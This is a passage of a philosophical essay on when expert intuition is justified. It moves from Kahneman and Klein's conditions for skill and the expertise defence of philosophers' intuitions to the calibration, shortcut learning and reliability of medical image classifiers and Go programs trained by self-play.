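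A cue can be valid without making the outcome certain. Good poker players lose plenty of hands, but they get better at recognising favourable bets, so poker meets the first condition. When cues are valid but weak, like those that predict which few borrowers will default on a loan, people tend to miss them or apply them inconsistently, and a formula does better.

The second condition can fail even when the first holds. Firefighters may have learned how ordinary buildings burn, but not how a skyscraper behaves after an impact damages the heat shielding on its supports. Kahneman and Klein admit that baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn, yet the scouts paid too much attention to how a player looked. So the two conditions are necessary for skill but don't guarantee it.

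They also apply to tasks, not to whole professions. James Shanteau's 1992 review of research on expertise found that livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots, among others, had real expertise, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. A financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a firm will sell its products but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap. Neither the analyst nor the client can easily tell which judgements the analyst is skilled at.

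### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes kind learning environments, where feedback accurately shows people how good their judgements are, from wicked ones, where it misleads them. His best example, taken from the physician Lewis Thomas, is a doctor in the early twentieth century who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected the ones he had picked out, and their illness seemed to confirm his hunches.

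The doctor got enough feedback, and he got it fairly soon. Suppose he picked out 20 patients, felt 50% sure that each would fall ill, and infected ten of them, while almost none of the patients he left alone fell ill. He would be perfectly calibrated on the 20, and his hunches would separate the sick from the healthy better than those of any careful colleague. A calibration score can't reveal that a judge is causing the outcomes, but the doctor would have been found out quickly if he had written down his hunches without touching the patients.

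### Why feeling sure is a poor guide

People can't reliably tell, by looking inward, whether a hunch comes from skill or from a rough shortcut. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this with a puzzle that Shane Frederick studied. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer is 5 cents, but almost everyone thinks of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Checking takes a few seconds, yet about half the students at Harvard, MIT and Princeton got it wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective universities.

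People's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, whatever its quality, so weak evidence that repeats itself can make them very sure. This would explain why Kahneman's interviews felt so convincing. An hour with one candidate produces a coherent picture of him, which feels like knowledge even if it has nothing to do with how he will behave under fire.

Kahneman and Klein say that the correlation between confidence and accuracy is not consistently high, but they also describe professionals who seem to know their limits. Weather forecasters and engineers typically refuse to give opinions outside their own area. They work with standard methods, get clear feedback and suffer directly from their mistakes. The chick sexers, who called over a colleague for doubtful birds, seem to have been in the same position. Good feedback may therefore teach people when to be sure as well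 as what to say. However, people can't tell from how sure they feel whether their feedback has been good. Kahneman and Klein recommend looking at the environment and at the judge's history of learning in it.

### Philosophers as expert judges

Philosophers rely heavily on intuitions in the debate over justification. BonJour's objection to externalism, for example, rests on readers' intuitions about Norman the clairvoyant. Whether such intuitions count as evidence depends partly on whether anyone has had the chance to develop good ones.

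The issue became pressing when experimenters found that ordinary people's verdicts on imagined cases change with irrelevant details, such as the order in which they hear the cases. Many philosophers replied that the participants were mostly untrained, and that training makes a philosopher's intuitions more reliable. This reply is known as the expertise defence. Kirk Ludwig points out that nobody distrusts mathematicians' intuitions about infinite series just because most people's are poor. Similarly, Timothy Williamson notes that physicists don't suspend their work just because undergraduates with no training in physics are bad at laboratory experiments. He concludes that critics should produce serious evidence before they ask philosophers to change their methods.

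Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, object that the defence relies on the empirical claim that philosophical training protects people from the mistakes the experiments revealed. Experience alone doesn't establish this, since stockbrokers can have a lot of experience without becoming good at picking stocks. They consider several suggestions about what philosophers' expertise might consist in, including practical know-how in thinking about hypothetical cases, and conclude that none gives good reason to accept the claim.

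Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman have since tested this directly by giving philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order changed the philosophers' verdicts at least as much as anyone else's. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann report a large online study of whether five well-known biases affect moral philosophers. Some of them affected even expert ethicists, although the ethicists did slightly better than laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann regard the question as far from settled. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, accepts that such studies have called ethicists' expertise seriously into question, but still defends the way ethicists use imagined cases.

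These experiments can show that a group is unreliable in one respect, but not that it is reliable, because a person could give the same verdict in every order and be wrong every time. An experimenter would need to know the right answers to measure accuracy.

### Whether agreement can train an intuition

Jesper Ryberg thinks the lack of right answers ruins the comparison with other experts. Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* defends the comparison against two of his arguments.

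Ryberg argues that an expert's intuition about a difficult proof or chess position must come from experience, because beginners usually have no intuition about it. But people who have never studied philosophy have strong and immediate moral intuitions, which suggests that philosophers' intuitions don't come from their special experience. Rini replies that laypeople also have firm opinions about how objects will move, what their symptoms mean and whether a defendant is guilty, yet physicists, doctors and judges are still experts. It seems right that experience can improve a capacity people already have, so Ryberg's argument fails.

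Ryberg's other argument is closer to Kahneman and Klein's second condition. A mathematician can find out whether a proof works, and a chess player can find out who won, but a philosopher who rejects a moral theory because it has a repugnant consequence doesn't later discover that she was right. Often the intuition is the only evidence. Rini answers that philosophers do check their intuitions, by seeing whether they fit with other intuitions and with general principles. She adds that people can check what they see only against other things they perceive. Physicists and doctors also justify their observations by how well they fit together, so on her view they wouldn't be experts either if fit weren't a good enough check.

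Rini acknowledges that medical theories can be tested on patients, but replies in a footnote that such tests may not be fully independent, because doctors describe the results in terms of their theories. That may be so, but a blood test is still independent enough to show a nurse that her hunch about an infant was wrong, and philosophers have no comparable test. Law is a closer parallel to philosophy, since lawyers assess a ruling by other rulings and principles, and court judges are on Shanteau's list of poor performers. Rini does achieve her more modest aim of showing that Ryberg hasn't ruled out moral expertise, but her argument gives little reason to think that philosophers have any.

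Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, replies to Ryberg that philosophers get enough feedback about their intuitions to make some improvement likely. They consider many more cases than other people, and find out indirectly whether other considerations support their verdicts. Andow concedes that this feedback is rarely fast, clear or completely reliable. Kahneman and Klein's second condition requires rapid and unequivocal feedback, so philosophy meets it poorly at best. Andow also notes that philosophers never practise having intuitions the way musicians practise scales, and he suspects that most would find the idea absurd. If training sharpened their intuitions, such exercises ought to be an obvious part of it.

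Much of the feedback philosophers do receive comes from each other. In a post on his book *Forming Impressions*, Chudnoff describes much of philosophy as philosophers talking each other into what they consider better intuitions. This can be useful, as a colleague may point out a feature of the case that someone had missed. But it also resembles the typhoid ward, because the standard verdict helps produce the agreement that seems to confirm it. A student who gives an unusual verdict hears the standard one, and may come to share it or drop the subject. After a generation, most people in the field agree about the case and take their agreement as a sign that the intuition is sound, though they would have agreed even if the standard verdict had been false.

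Agreement does count for something when people reach it independently. Sexers who disagreed about a bird also had the option of cutting it open.

### Moral intuition as something learned

Some philosophers are more optimistic because they think moral intuitions come from ordinary life and owe little to philosophical training. James Woodward and John Allman, and separately Peter Railton, claim that sophisticated learning systems produce these intuitions. In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) argues that people acquire moral understanding through the same general processes they use to learn about the physical and social world. They form expectations, compare them with what happens, and adjust. He traces the idea back to David Hume and sees its modern successors in reinforcement learning and in Bayesian updating, which revises probabilities as evidence comes in.

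There is good evidence that such systems are powerful. When a rat rests or sleeps after exploring a maze, its brain replays routes through the maze, including in directions the rat never ran. Its brain also begins to show activity corresponding to short cuts it has never taken. The rat is evidently building a model of the maze, not just repeating habits. Railton thinks that infants build similar models of the people around them, and that they come to represent the value of an action from other points of view as well as their own.

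Railton applies this to the trolley problems. Most people think it is permissible to flip a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Critics often take this as a sign that moral intuitions are confused. Railton informally polled his students on these cases and some variants, asking how much they would trust someone who acted in each way. Bioethics Today's *In Defense of Intuition* reports that trust stayed about the same for the person who flips the switch and fell for the one who pushes the man off the footbridge. It also fell for someone who merely beckons a man to his death, but rose for someone who pushes a man in a case set on a bus. Perhaps people's intuitions reflect what they have learned about the sort of person who would do such a thing. The polls can't rule out the opposite explanation, that the students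 distrusted the agent because they already thought the act was wrong.

Railton points out that *learning* is also a success term, so moral learning needs some standard of getting things right. He avoids choosing a moral theory by listing standards that rival theories share. Moral thinking should be impartial, general and consistent, should not appeal to special authorities, should guide thought and action, and should take account of harm and benefit. Two people could meet all of these sensible standards and still disagree about the footbridge case.

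*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* accepts that sophisticated learning mechanisms produce moral intuitions, but argues that philosophers who rely on particular intuitions in argument must still give reasons to trust them. Greene (2017) calls his reply to Railton a "friendly counterpoint". He thinks they differ in emphasis but don't fundamentally disagree about what learning through feelings can and can't do.

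The objection is strong, because a learning mechanism can only be as good as its feedback. The typhoid doctor learned from experience as a good learner should. He noticed a pattern, tested it and became more confident as the cases accumulated.

Moral intuition may be another case of fractionated expertise. People who trust someone often find out whether he lets them down, and people who hurt a friend usually see the result, so everyday life provides valid cues and reasonably good feedback on these matters. Railton has elsewhere used the example of a lawyer who correctly senses that a trial is going badly for her client, and the jury's verdict will show whether she was right. But people can't learn from any later event whether it was *wrong* to push the man off the footbridge. Someone raised in a society that approves of slavery could learn to predict suffering, blame and betrayal very accurately,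 and everyone whose opinion he respects could still agree with him when he judges that slavery is permissible.

One could reply that moral intuitions don't need to be reliable. The forum post *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* distinguishes intuitions that serve as predictions, such as a grandmaster's sense that White is winning, from those that express how compelling someone finds a principle. On this view, it makes no sense to ask how often the second kind is right. Philosophers would then not need to show a track record, but the reason for calling them experts would also disappear, since the expertise defence claims that their intuitions are more reliable.

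### What the two conditions leave open

Kahneman and Klein base trust in intuition on reliability. If an environment has valid cues and an expert has had long practice with clear feedback, it is reasonable to expect her judgements to be right more often than a novice's. This is indirect evidence, useful mainly when nobody has measured how often she is right, and the baseball scouts show that it can mislead.

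Whether reliability is enough for justification is a separate question, and the typhoid doctor makes it harder to answer. Suppose his hands infected nearly every patient he examined. His hunches would then be mostly true, and a simple process reliabilist would have to call them justified. A reliabilist might answer that the process has to be reliable without his interference. That seems reasonable for diagnosis, but many justified beliefs help to make themselves true. For example, a climber's belief that she can make a jump may give her the confidence she needs to make it.

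Someone who thinks that justification requires reasons can also use the two conditions. A fire commander may never have kept a record of how often her hunches were right, but she may know that buildings usually give some warning before they collapse and that she has seen hundreds of them burn. That knowledge gives her a reason to trust her sense that a floor is about to collapse. Kahneman, as a young assessor, had good reason to distrust his impressions of the candidates, however vivid they remained, because he had seen the figures from the officer school.

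## An image classifier taught by labelled examples

A medical image classifier takes in a scan and gives a probability that it shows a disease. It learns under better conditions than most of the professionals Kahneman and Klein discuss, because every training scan comes with an answer. Grindrod (2019) describes the method in *Computational Beliefs*, using lung cancer as the example. Developers pair each scan with a verdict on whether it shows a cancer. An algorithm then classifies the scans and adjusts the classifier's parameters until the results match the verdicts well enough. Trainee chick sexers learned in much the same way.

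Each training scan has a label, a verdict on whether the scan shows disease, and training treats that label as correct. A classifier trained on labels from biopsies therefore learns to predict disease, but one trained on labels from radiologists' reports learns to predict what radiologists write, including their mistakes.

### How labels train confidence

A classifier also learns from labels how confident to be. Suppose it gives a scan a probability $q$ of disease. The usual penalty, log loss, is $-\ln q$ if the label is "disease" and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it is "no disease". A classifier that gives a healthy patient's scan a 99% chance of disease gets a penalty of 4.6, while one that gives it 50% gets 0.7. The hatchery, by contrast, charged chick sexers 35 cents for a wrong bird however sure they had been. Pretraining applies log loss to a language model's predictions of the next token.

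Now suppose that 70% of the scans with a certain look show disease, and that the classifier gives all of them the same $q$. Its average penalty is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The average penalty is lowest where its derivative, $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, equals zero, at $q = 0.7$. The penalty there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, 0.76 at 0.9 and 1.39 at 0.99. Although every label is yes or no, the classifier minimises its average penalty by giving the share of such scans that show disease. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

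### Why large networks can still be overconfident

This argument assumes that the classifier gives the same probability to all scans that look alike, but a large neural network doesn't have to. No two scans match pixel for pixel, so a network with millions of weights can learn the label of each training scan separately. It can then give nearly 100% to the 70 scans in every 100 that show disease and nearly 0% to the other 30, which brings the penalty close to zero. The memorised labels don't help it classify a new patient's scan, but it still tends to give that scan an extreme probability.

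*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, published by Chuan Guo and colleagues in 2017, compared a small network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer network on photographs in 100 categories. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The large one made fewer mistakes but was much too confident. Late in the training of one such network, log loss on new photographs got worse while accuracy on them was still improving.

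Guo and colleagues also found a simple repair that worked well, called temperature scaling. A network that chooses between disease and no disease first computes a score $z$, which is positive when disease is the likelier answer, and then converts it into a probability:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. After training, developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on labelled scans they had set aside. If $T$ is 2, a scan with a score of 4 goes from 98% to 88%, and one with a score of −4 from 2% to 12%. A multi-category version of the method cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from about 0.165 to about 0.013 on the photographs in 100 categories.

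Temperature scaling never changes which of two scans gets the higher probability of disease, so it doesn't make the classifier any better at telling diseased scans from healthy ones. If the classifier missed small tumours before, it will still miss them. The developers choose the temperature using scans they set aside, so it suits only patients like the ones those scans came from.

Training a large network on labels often makes it overconfident, but not always. In the 2021 paper *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Matthias Minderer and colleagues found that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, especially those that didn't use convolution, the pattern-matching operation of earlier networks. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the improvement.

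### A high score from the wrong cue

A classifier can also be well calibrated on its test scans for a bad reason. It may rely on a shortcut, a cue that happens to correlate with the label in the training data. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, mentions a well-known classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

John Zech and colleagues gave a medical example in their 2018 paper *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% showed pneumonia, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% did. A network trained on both sets reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. Another network could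 tell NIH X-rays from Mount Sinai ones more than 99.9% of the time, partly by using a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

A classifier can score well on such a test by knowing only which hospital each X-ray came from. A rule that gave every Mount Sinai X-ray a 34.2% chance of pneumonia and every NIH one a 1.2% chance would be perfectly calibrated on the combined set. Zech and colleagues calculated that sorting the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. But this rule can't distinguish Mount Sinai patients who have pneumonia from those who don't, because it gives them all the same estimate.

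To test whether the pneumonia networks relied on the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals, the researchers increased it by choosing training X-rays so that pneumonia was ten times as common at one site as at the other. The network's scores rose at those two sites but not at Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used a shortcut, though it can't show how much the shortcut contributed to any single verdict.

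### Whose justification is at stake

Suppose such a classifier gives a new patient in Indiana a 90% chance of pneumonia, and she does have it. Whether that judgement is justified depends on whether we are asking about the system, its developer or the doctor who uses it.

The classifier cannot give reasons for its verdict, so only an account like process reliabilism could count that verdict as justified. Even then, the verdict would have to be something like a belief, and Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, doubt that current systems have beliefs in the full sense.

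The developer's test result, an AUROC of 0.931, is a good reason to expect the classifier to do well on a similar mixture of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It is a much weaker reason to trust its judgements on X-rays from Indiana, and hardly any reason once the developer has seen how well hospital identity predicts the labels.

The doctor may know only that someone tested the program and found it accurate. Grindrod thinks beliefs based on a learning algorithm can be justified, and compares them to beliefs based on an instrument. A driver who takes another road because Google Maps reports a traffic jam seems to act reasonably, even without knowing how the program works. The doctor in Indiana may be just as reasonable, even if the metal token produced the verdict. An internalist can call her belief justified because she had good reason to trust the test. For a reliabilist, the answer depends on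 how often the program is right in cases like this one. Grindrod also thinks such beliefs leave gaps in responsibility. If the doctor had no way to spot the fault and the developer never saw the patient, it is hard to say who should have known better.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Nico Formanek adapted reliabilism to this situation and called their version computational reliabilism. They hold that a person is justified in believing a computer's result if a reliable computational process produced it. Unlike ordinary process reliabilists, they also want people to be able to give reasons for thinking the process reliable, though people need not explain the program's inner workings. They look for those reasons in validation of the program, tests of its robustness, its past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

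In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán sorts such reasons into three groups of "reliability indicators". The last column of the table applies them to the pneumonia classifier.

| Indicator | What it covers | A question about the pneumonia classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness | Data, design, coding, testing and maintenance | Does its accuracy hold up at a new hospital? |
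| Scientific practice | Expert knowledge, and agreement with established theories and evidence | Do its verdicts depend on signs that doctors connect with pneumonia? |
| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication and acceptance by the relevant communities | Have independent researchers tested it and argued over the results? |

No single indicator is enough, and each one's importance varies with the use. Durán illustrates this with a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 730 of which showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network reached an AUROC of 0.954, which Durán describes as being right about 95% of the time, although that isn't quite what an AUROC measures. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its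 accuracy fell to 48%, so it hadn't simply memorised the pictures.

Durán still thinks that nobody is justified in believing someone is a criminal because this network classified them as one. The network did well on a technical indicator, but it had no connection to any accepted theory of crime. He must be right that the belief is unjustified, but a reliabilist needs to explain why a missing theory matters if the answers are mostly right. The best explanation is probably that a theory helps people guess where the network will stop being accurate. Without one, there is no reason to expect a pattern in 1,850 photographs to hold for anyone else, and Durán wonders whether the network would stay accurate on a larger and more varied set.

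He makes a similar point about Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to those of local doctors. Durán concludes that such systems may be reliable only locally. (Agreement with local doctors isn't quite the same thing as being right, of course.)

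### The person reading the screen

Schmidt and Blatt disagree with computational reliabilism about what has to be reliable. A computer's result becomes a person's belief only after the person has interpreted it, so they want to assess the whole process, including the person. They discuss a robot that helps police explore places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. Suppose its screen shows "door, 100%". A newcomer may take this to mean that there is certainly a door ahead, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

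A classifier with an expected calibration error of zero could still leave its users badly calibrated if they treat every figure above 80% as certain. Conversely, a radiologist who knew about the metal token could do well with a flawed classifier by ignoring its output whenever the picture came from an unfamiliar hospital.

Most users can't judge a system's limits, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them. The certifiers would have access to a "construction model" that lists the main design choices and the problems the developers foresee. They would also check that users had suitable training. Certification would give the doctor in Indiana a better reason to trust the classifier than a general assurance that it is accurate. Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge that it would also bring back some of the transparency that computational reliabilism was meant to do without.

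### Reliable over which cases?

All of this assumes that a classifier has a definite degree of reliability. Buijsman (2023) argues in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* that reliability depends on which cases one counts. If every possible input counts, almost no image classifier is reliable, because most combinations of pixels are meaningless static and most classifiers can't answer "I don't know". Classifiers can also fail on realistic pictures. In one experiment he cites, a classifier recognised a school bus and a motor scooter in their usual positions with 100% confidence, but mistook the bus on its side for a snowplough and the scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute. It misclassified 97% of the possible poses.

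Restricting the count to normal cases may not be enough, because normal cases can differ a lot from each other. Programs that guessed people's sex from their faces were right about 99% of the time for white men, but their accuracy for other groups was as much as 34.4 percentage points lower. An average over everyone would mislead both white men and people in those other groups. Programs can also become less reliable when circumstances change. Those that forecast demand for products worked well until the covid-19 pandemic changed what people bought.

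Buijsman proposes to judge a system's reliability only by cases that have a similar input to the one at hand and involve a similar conclusion, including cases where that conclusion would have been right but the system missed it. For the patient in Indiana, these would be X-rays like hers that the classifier called pneumonia or that did show pneumonia. The range of cases has to be fairly wide, or a method that is right by luck will seem reliable. Someone who multiplies by adding gets the right answer for two times two, and would look perfectly reliable if that were the only case counted. Buijsman also requires that the reliability not be accidental, and suggests that the way training fits a system to its inputs can ensure this.

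The proposal deals well with the shortcut if similar X-rays have to come from the same hospital, because a rule that only recognises hospitals then gives them all the same probability and gets no credit for telling the sick from the healthy. But X-rays can be similar in many respects. The relevant ones are presumably those that matter for pneumonia, and identifying them takes medical knowledge. The condition about accidents helps less than it might seem to, because the network's use of the hospital was no accident either, but a result of training. Buijsman leaves a fuller account of non-accidental reliability for later work, and reliabilists seem to need one here.

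### One terrible mistake

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that counting correct answers isn't enough, whatever the range, because a single grave error can destroy trust in a system even if it barely changes the error rate. Durán gives the example of a face recognition program that has always identified the right suspects and then flags an innocent person. Another example is the guidance software that had worked on the Ariane 4 rocket. On the first Ariane 5, it produced a number too large for the memory space set aside for it, which led the rocket to destroy itself about 37 seconds after launch.

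Durán replies that people should first find out what sort of error it was. A freak malfunction leaves the system as reliable as it was. If conditions have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face recognition cameras, users can suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program. If the original grounds for trust were faulty, users should look for better ones. If developers overlooked something, finding it may take public or scientific debate. For example, a program that scores patients for drug misuse flagged one woman because it counted her pets' prescriptions as her own.

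To check whether an error was bad luck, Durán proposes running the program at least twice under similar conditions and treating the error as systematic if it recurs. Rerunning the same scan won't work for many classifiers, because a network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer every time. A second X-ray of the same patient would be a better test.

Humphreys's objection is partly right, because an outrageous mistake can reveal how a system works. If a classifier confidently finds pneumonia in an X-ray of a foot, its error rate hardly changes, but its users learn that it wasn't detecting what they thought. That gives them a reason to doubt its verdicts on other unusual pictures, including ones they haven't tested. If Humphreys means that one bad mistake is always enough to end trust, however, he asks too much, since no radiologist could meet that standard.

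### When the stakes are moral

Schmidt and Blatt would raise the standard of reliability when mistakes would do more harm. They start from a familiar example in which you want to deposit a cheque on Friday, see a long queue, remember that the bank usually opens on Saturdays and go home. If missing the deposit would cost you a small fine, it seems fair to say you know that the bank will be open. If it would be a disaster, you ought to check. Some philosophers deny that the stakes affect what anyone knows, but even they can agree that people should check more carefully before acting when more is at stake.

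In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) accept that reliability can justify believing an opaque program's output, but argue that for some decisions even a higher standard of accuracy isn't enough. They discuss COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely prisoners are to commit another crime. Its score reflects how often people in a statistical group were arrested again, and a prisoner can't point out special circumstances to the program or argue with the score. They hold that a morally serious decision has to be open to challenge and that somebody has to answer for it, and they want human procedures around the program to provide both.

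This seems right, but it is an objection to a way of making decisions more than to reliabilism about belief. A doctor could be justified in believing that a scan shows cancer and still do wrong by operating before the patient could ask for a biopsy. The objection also applies to people, such as a parole officer who keeps someone in prison on a hunch she can't explain, however good her hunches are.

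### Whether reliability is all a machine can have

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models can be justified only in the reliabilist's sense. Someone who follows the proof that there are infinite numbers of different sizes understands why the conclusion is true, while someone who trusts the textbook only has it from a reliable source. Hila thinks a language model is always in the second position. It passes on conclusions that people have already reasoned out, but has no access to what makes them well founded and can't weigh evidence for itself. In Sosa's terms, it has something like animal knowledge but not reflective knowledge.

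Some human experts are a problem for this argument, because they can't say what makes their judgements well founded either. Hila describes reflective knowledge in two ways. The first requires reasons that a person could state as premises, which the chick sexer of the legend doesn't have. The second requires awareness that one's way of forming beliefs is reliable, which a working sexer gets from her pay. So she can have reflective knowledge in the second sense without being able to say what about the bird led to her judgement.

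A language model, by contrast, can readily give reasons for an answer, but those reasons may have had little to do with how it reached the answer. Hatherley and colleagues point out that human experts' explanations have the same fault, so this fault alone can't separate all people from all machines. The better question is whether a model can be aware of its own reliability. Hila says that it would have to represent to itself the conditions under which it learns, and that engineers have so far been unable to build this ability because it escapes mathematical description. Hila gives little argument for this large claim. Developers can at least train models to state their confidence accurately, though that accuracy might not amount to awareness.

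Smart and colleagues compare an expert bird-watcher with a network that has processed millions of pictures of birds. Both are usually right, but neither can explain exactly how it identified a pink-spotted flycatcher. In their example, the bird-watcher says she knows because she is an expert. But that is a reason, and a fairly good one if other bird-watchers have checked her identifications over the years. The network can't offer this reason, although its developers can offer it on the network's behalf. The bird-watcher can also walk closer to a bird she is unsure about. A classifier can only give a doubtful scan a middling probability, and somebody else has to order the biopsy.

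## A Go program taught by winning and losing

The strongest Go programs learn to judge positions only from the results of games against themselves, without the human labels that an image classifier needs for its training scans. If learning from reward undermines a judgement, it ought to undermine the judgements of these programs.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Nobody can calculate all the ways a game might continue, so strong players rely on intuition to judge which side is ahead.

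AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, acquired something like that feel within hours. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it was given the rules and started from random moves. After eight hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, learns in much the same way. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports a fiftyfold reduction in computation over comparable methods.

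### How the program learns who is winning

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a number $v$ between −1 and 1. This number, the value estimate, is a forecast of how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. Training repeats three steps.

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a search, which means that it simulates many continuations, mostly through moves that the network rates highly. It then chooses among the moves according to how many simulations went through each.
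2. The rules settle who won. The result, $z$, is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. An algorithm adjusts the network so that $v$ comes closer to $z$ and the move probabilities come closer to the search's preferences. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that the algorithm draws its examples at random from recent games. The adjusted network then plays the next games.

The penalty for a bad forecast is $(z - v)^2$. Suppose the program wins 60% of its games from a certain kind of position and gives all such positions the same $v$. Its average penalty is

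$$L(v) = 0.6\,(1 - v)^2 + 0.4\,(-1 - v)^2$$

The average penalty is lowest at $v = 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, where it is 0.96. An overconfident estimate of 0.9 gives 1.45. In general, the best estimate for a program that wins a share $p$ of its games is $v = 2p - 1$, so a value of 0.2 means a 60% chance of winning and a value of 0.98 means 99%. If outcomes and estimates are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the penalty is four times the Brier score. It is therefore a proper scoring rule, and training on it pushes the program toward accurate confidence, as log loss does for a classifier.

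AlphaZero's 0.2 is a forecast of how often the program would win from that position if it also played the other side. This differs from the position's true value, which is the result if both sides played perfectly. One side would then be certain to win, so a perfect judge would only ever give +1 or −1.

A match in July 2026 shows the difference. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he entered the deciding game with an estimated 99% chance of winning, yet many experts had said beforehand that even one win in three would be a success. Both could be sensible. With two extra stones, a program playing a copy of itself would almost never lose, but Shin was not a copy of KataGo. (He lost the first game and won the other two.)

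### Three questions about a training signal

The result of a Go game is a reward for the moves, because a loss after 200 moves doesn't show which of them was bad or what would have been better. The same result is a correction for the value estimate, because $z$ is the number the estimate was supposed to match. The distinction between reward and correction is therefore too coarse to show what, if anything, is wrong with a way of learning. It helps to ask three separate questions about any training signal.

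A signal can track the truth, as a biopsy does, or an outcome, such as who won. It can also track somebody's approval, as it does when people rate a chat assistant's answers. Even in Go, the outcome can differ from the truth about a position, since a player can win from a lost position if the opponent blunders.

The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang* contrasts AlphaGo with a language model trained by simple reward, where training has to identify which of 100,000 or more tokens led to the right answer. AlphaGo's search proposes a better move at every turn, so there is a training signal for each move. But the search relies repeatedly on the program's own value estimate, and if that estimate is badly wrong about some kind of position, the search may well recommend bad moves there.

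A reward for winning can teach a program to choose good moves without making its confidence accurate. Suppose one move wins 60% of the time and another wins 50%. A program that estimated these chances at 99% and 98% would choose the same move as one that estimated them correctly. If both were rewarded only for winning, they would do equally well, and nothing in training would bring the inflated estimates down. AlphaZero avoids this because its training also penalises errors in the estimates.

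| Learner | What the signal tracks | How much it says | Does it bear on confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee chick sexer | The bird's sex, as an expert finds it | The right answer, since there are only two | No |
| Image classifier | The label, from a biopsy or a radiologist's report | The right answer | Yes, through log loss |
| AlphaZero's value estimate | The result of a game against itself | The actual outcome | Yes, through the squared penalty |
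| AlphaZero's choice of moves | The search's preferences | How strongly the search favoured each move | Not on its confidence of winning |
| A program rewarded only for winning | The result of the game | One score for the whole game | No |

### The argument from origins

A critic might say that none of this can justify the program's judgements, because of where they came from. The argument runs like this.

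1. The program judges positions as it does because training kept the dispositions that earned reward.
2. Reward is not truth, so training would have kept those dispositions whether or not the judgements were true.
3. If the judgements are true anyway, that is luck.
4. A judgement that is true only by luck is not justified.

The critic's last premise is about the luck of having a way of judging that works at all. Jerry was lucky in this way when he learned about copperheads from graffiti, and his belief does seem unjustified. Dharmottara's travellers also found their water by luck, but they were still justified in expecting it. Their eyes were generally good, and they were lucky only in what happened to be under a rock, so their case doesn't count against the premise.

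Philosophers have made this kind of argument about evolution. In a 2006 paper, *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Sharon Street observes that people who felt they ought to care for their children left more descendants than people who didn't. This explains why the judgement is so common, whether or not it is true. Moral realists, who think moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are, can then either call the match between our judgements and those truths a coincidence or claim that evolution favoured people who grasped moral truths, which Street considers poor science. She concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things.

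Alvin Plantinga makes a much broader argument. Natural selection acts on behaviour, he points out, and false beliefs can produce the right behaviour. He imagines Paul, a prehistoric man who likes the idea of being eaten but runs from every tiger he sees because he thinks that particular one is unlikely to eat him. Paul survives as well as anyone with true beliefs. Plantinga concludes that someone who believes in evolution without God has no reason to trust her own faculties, and so no reason to trust that belief.

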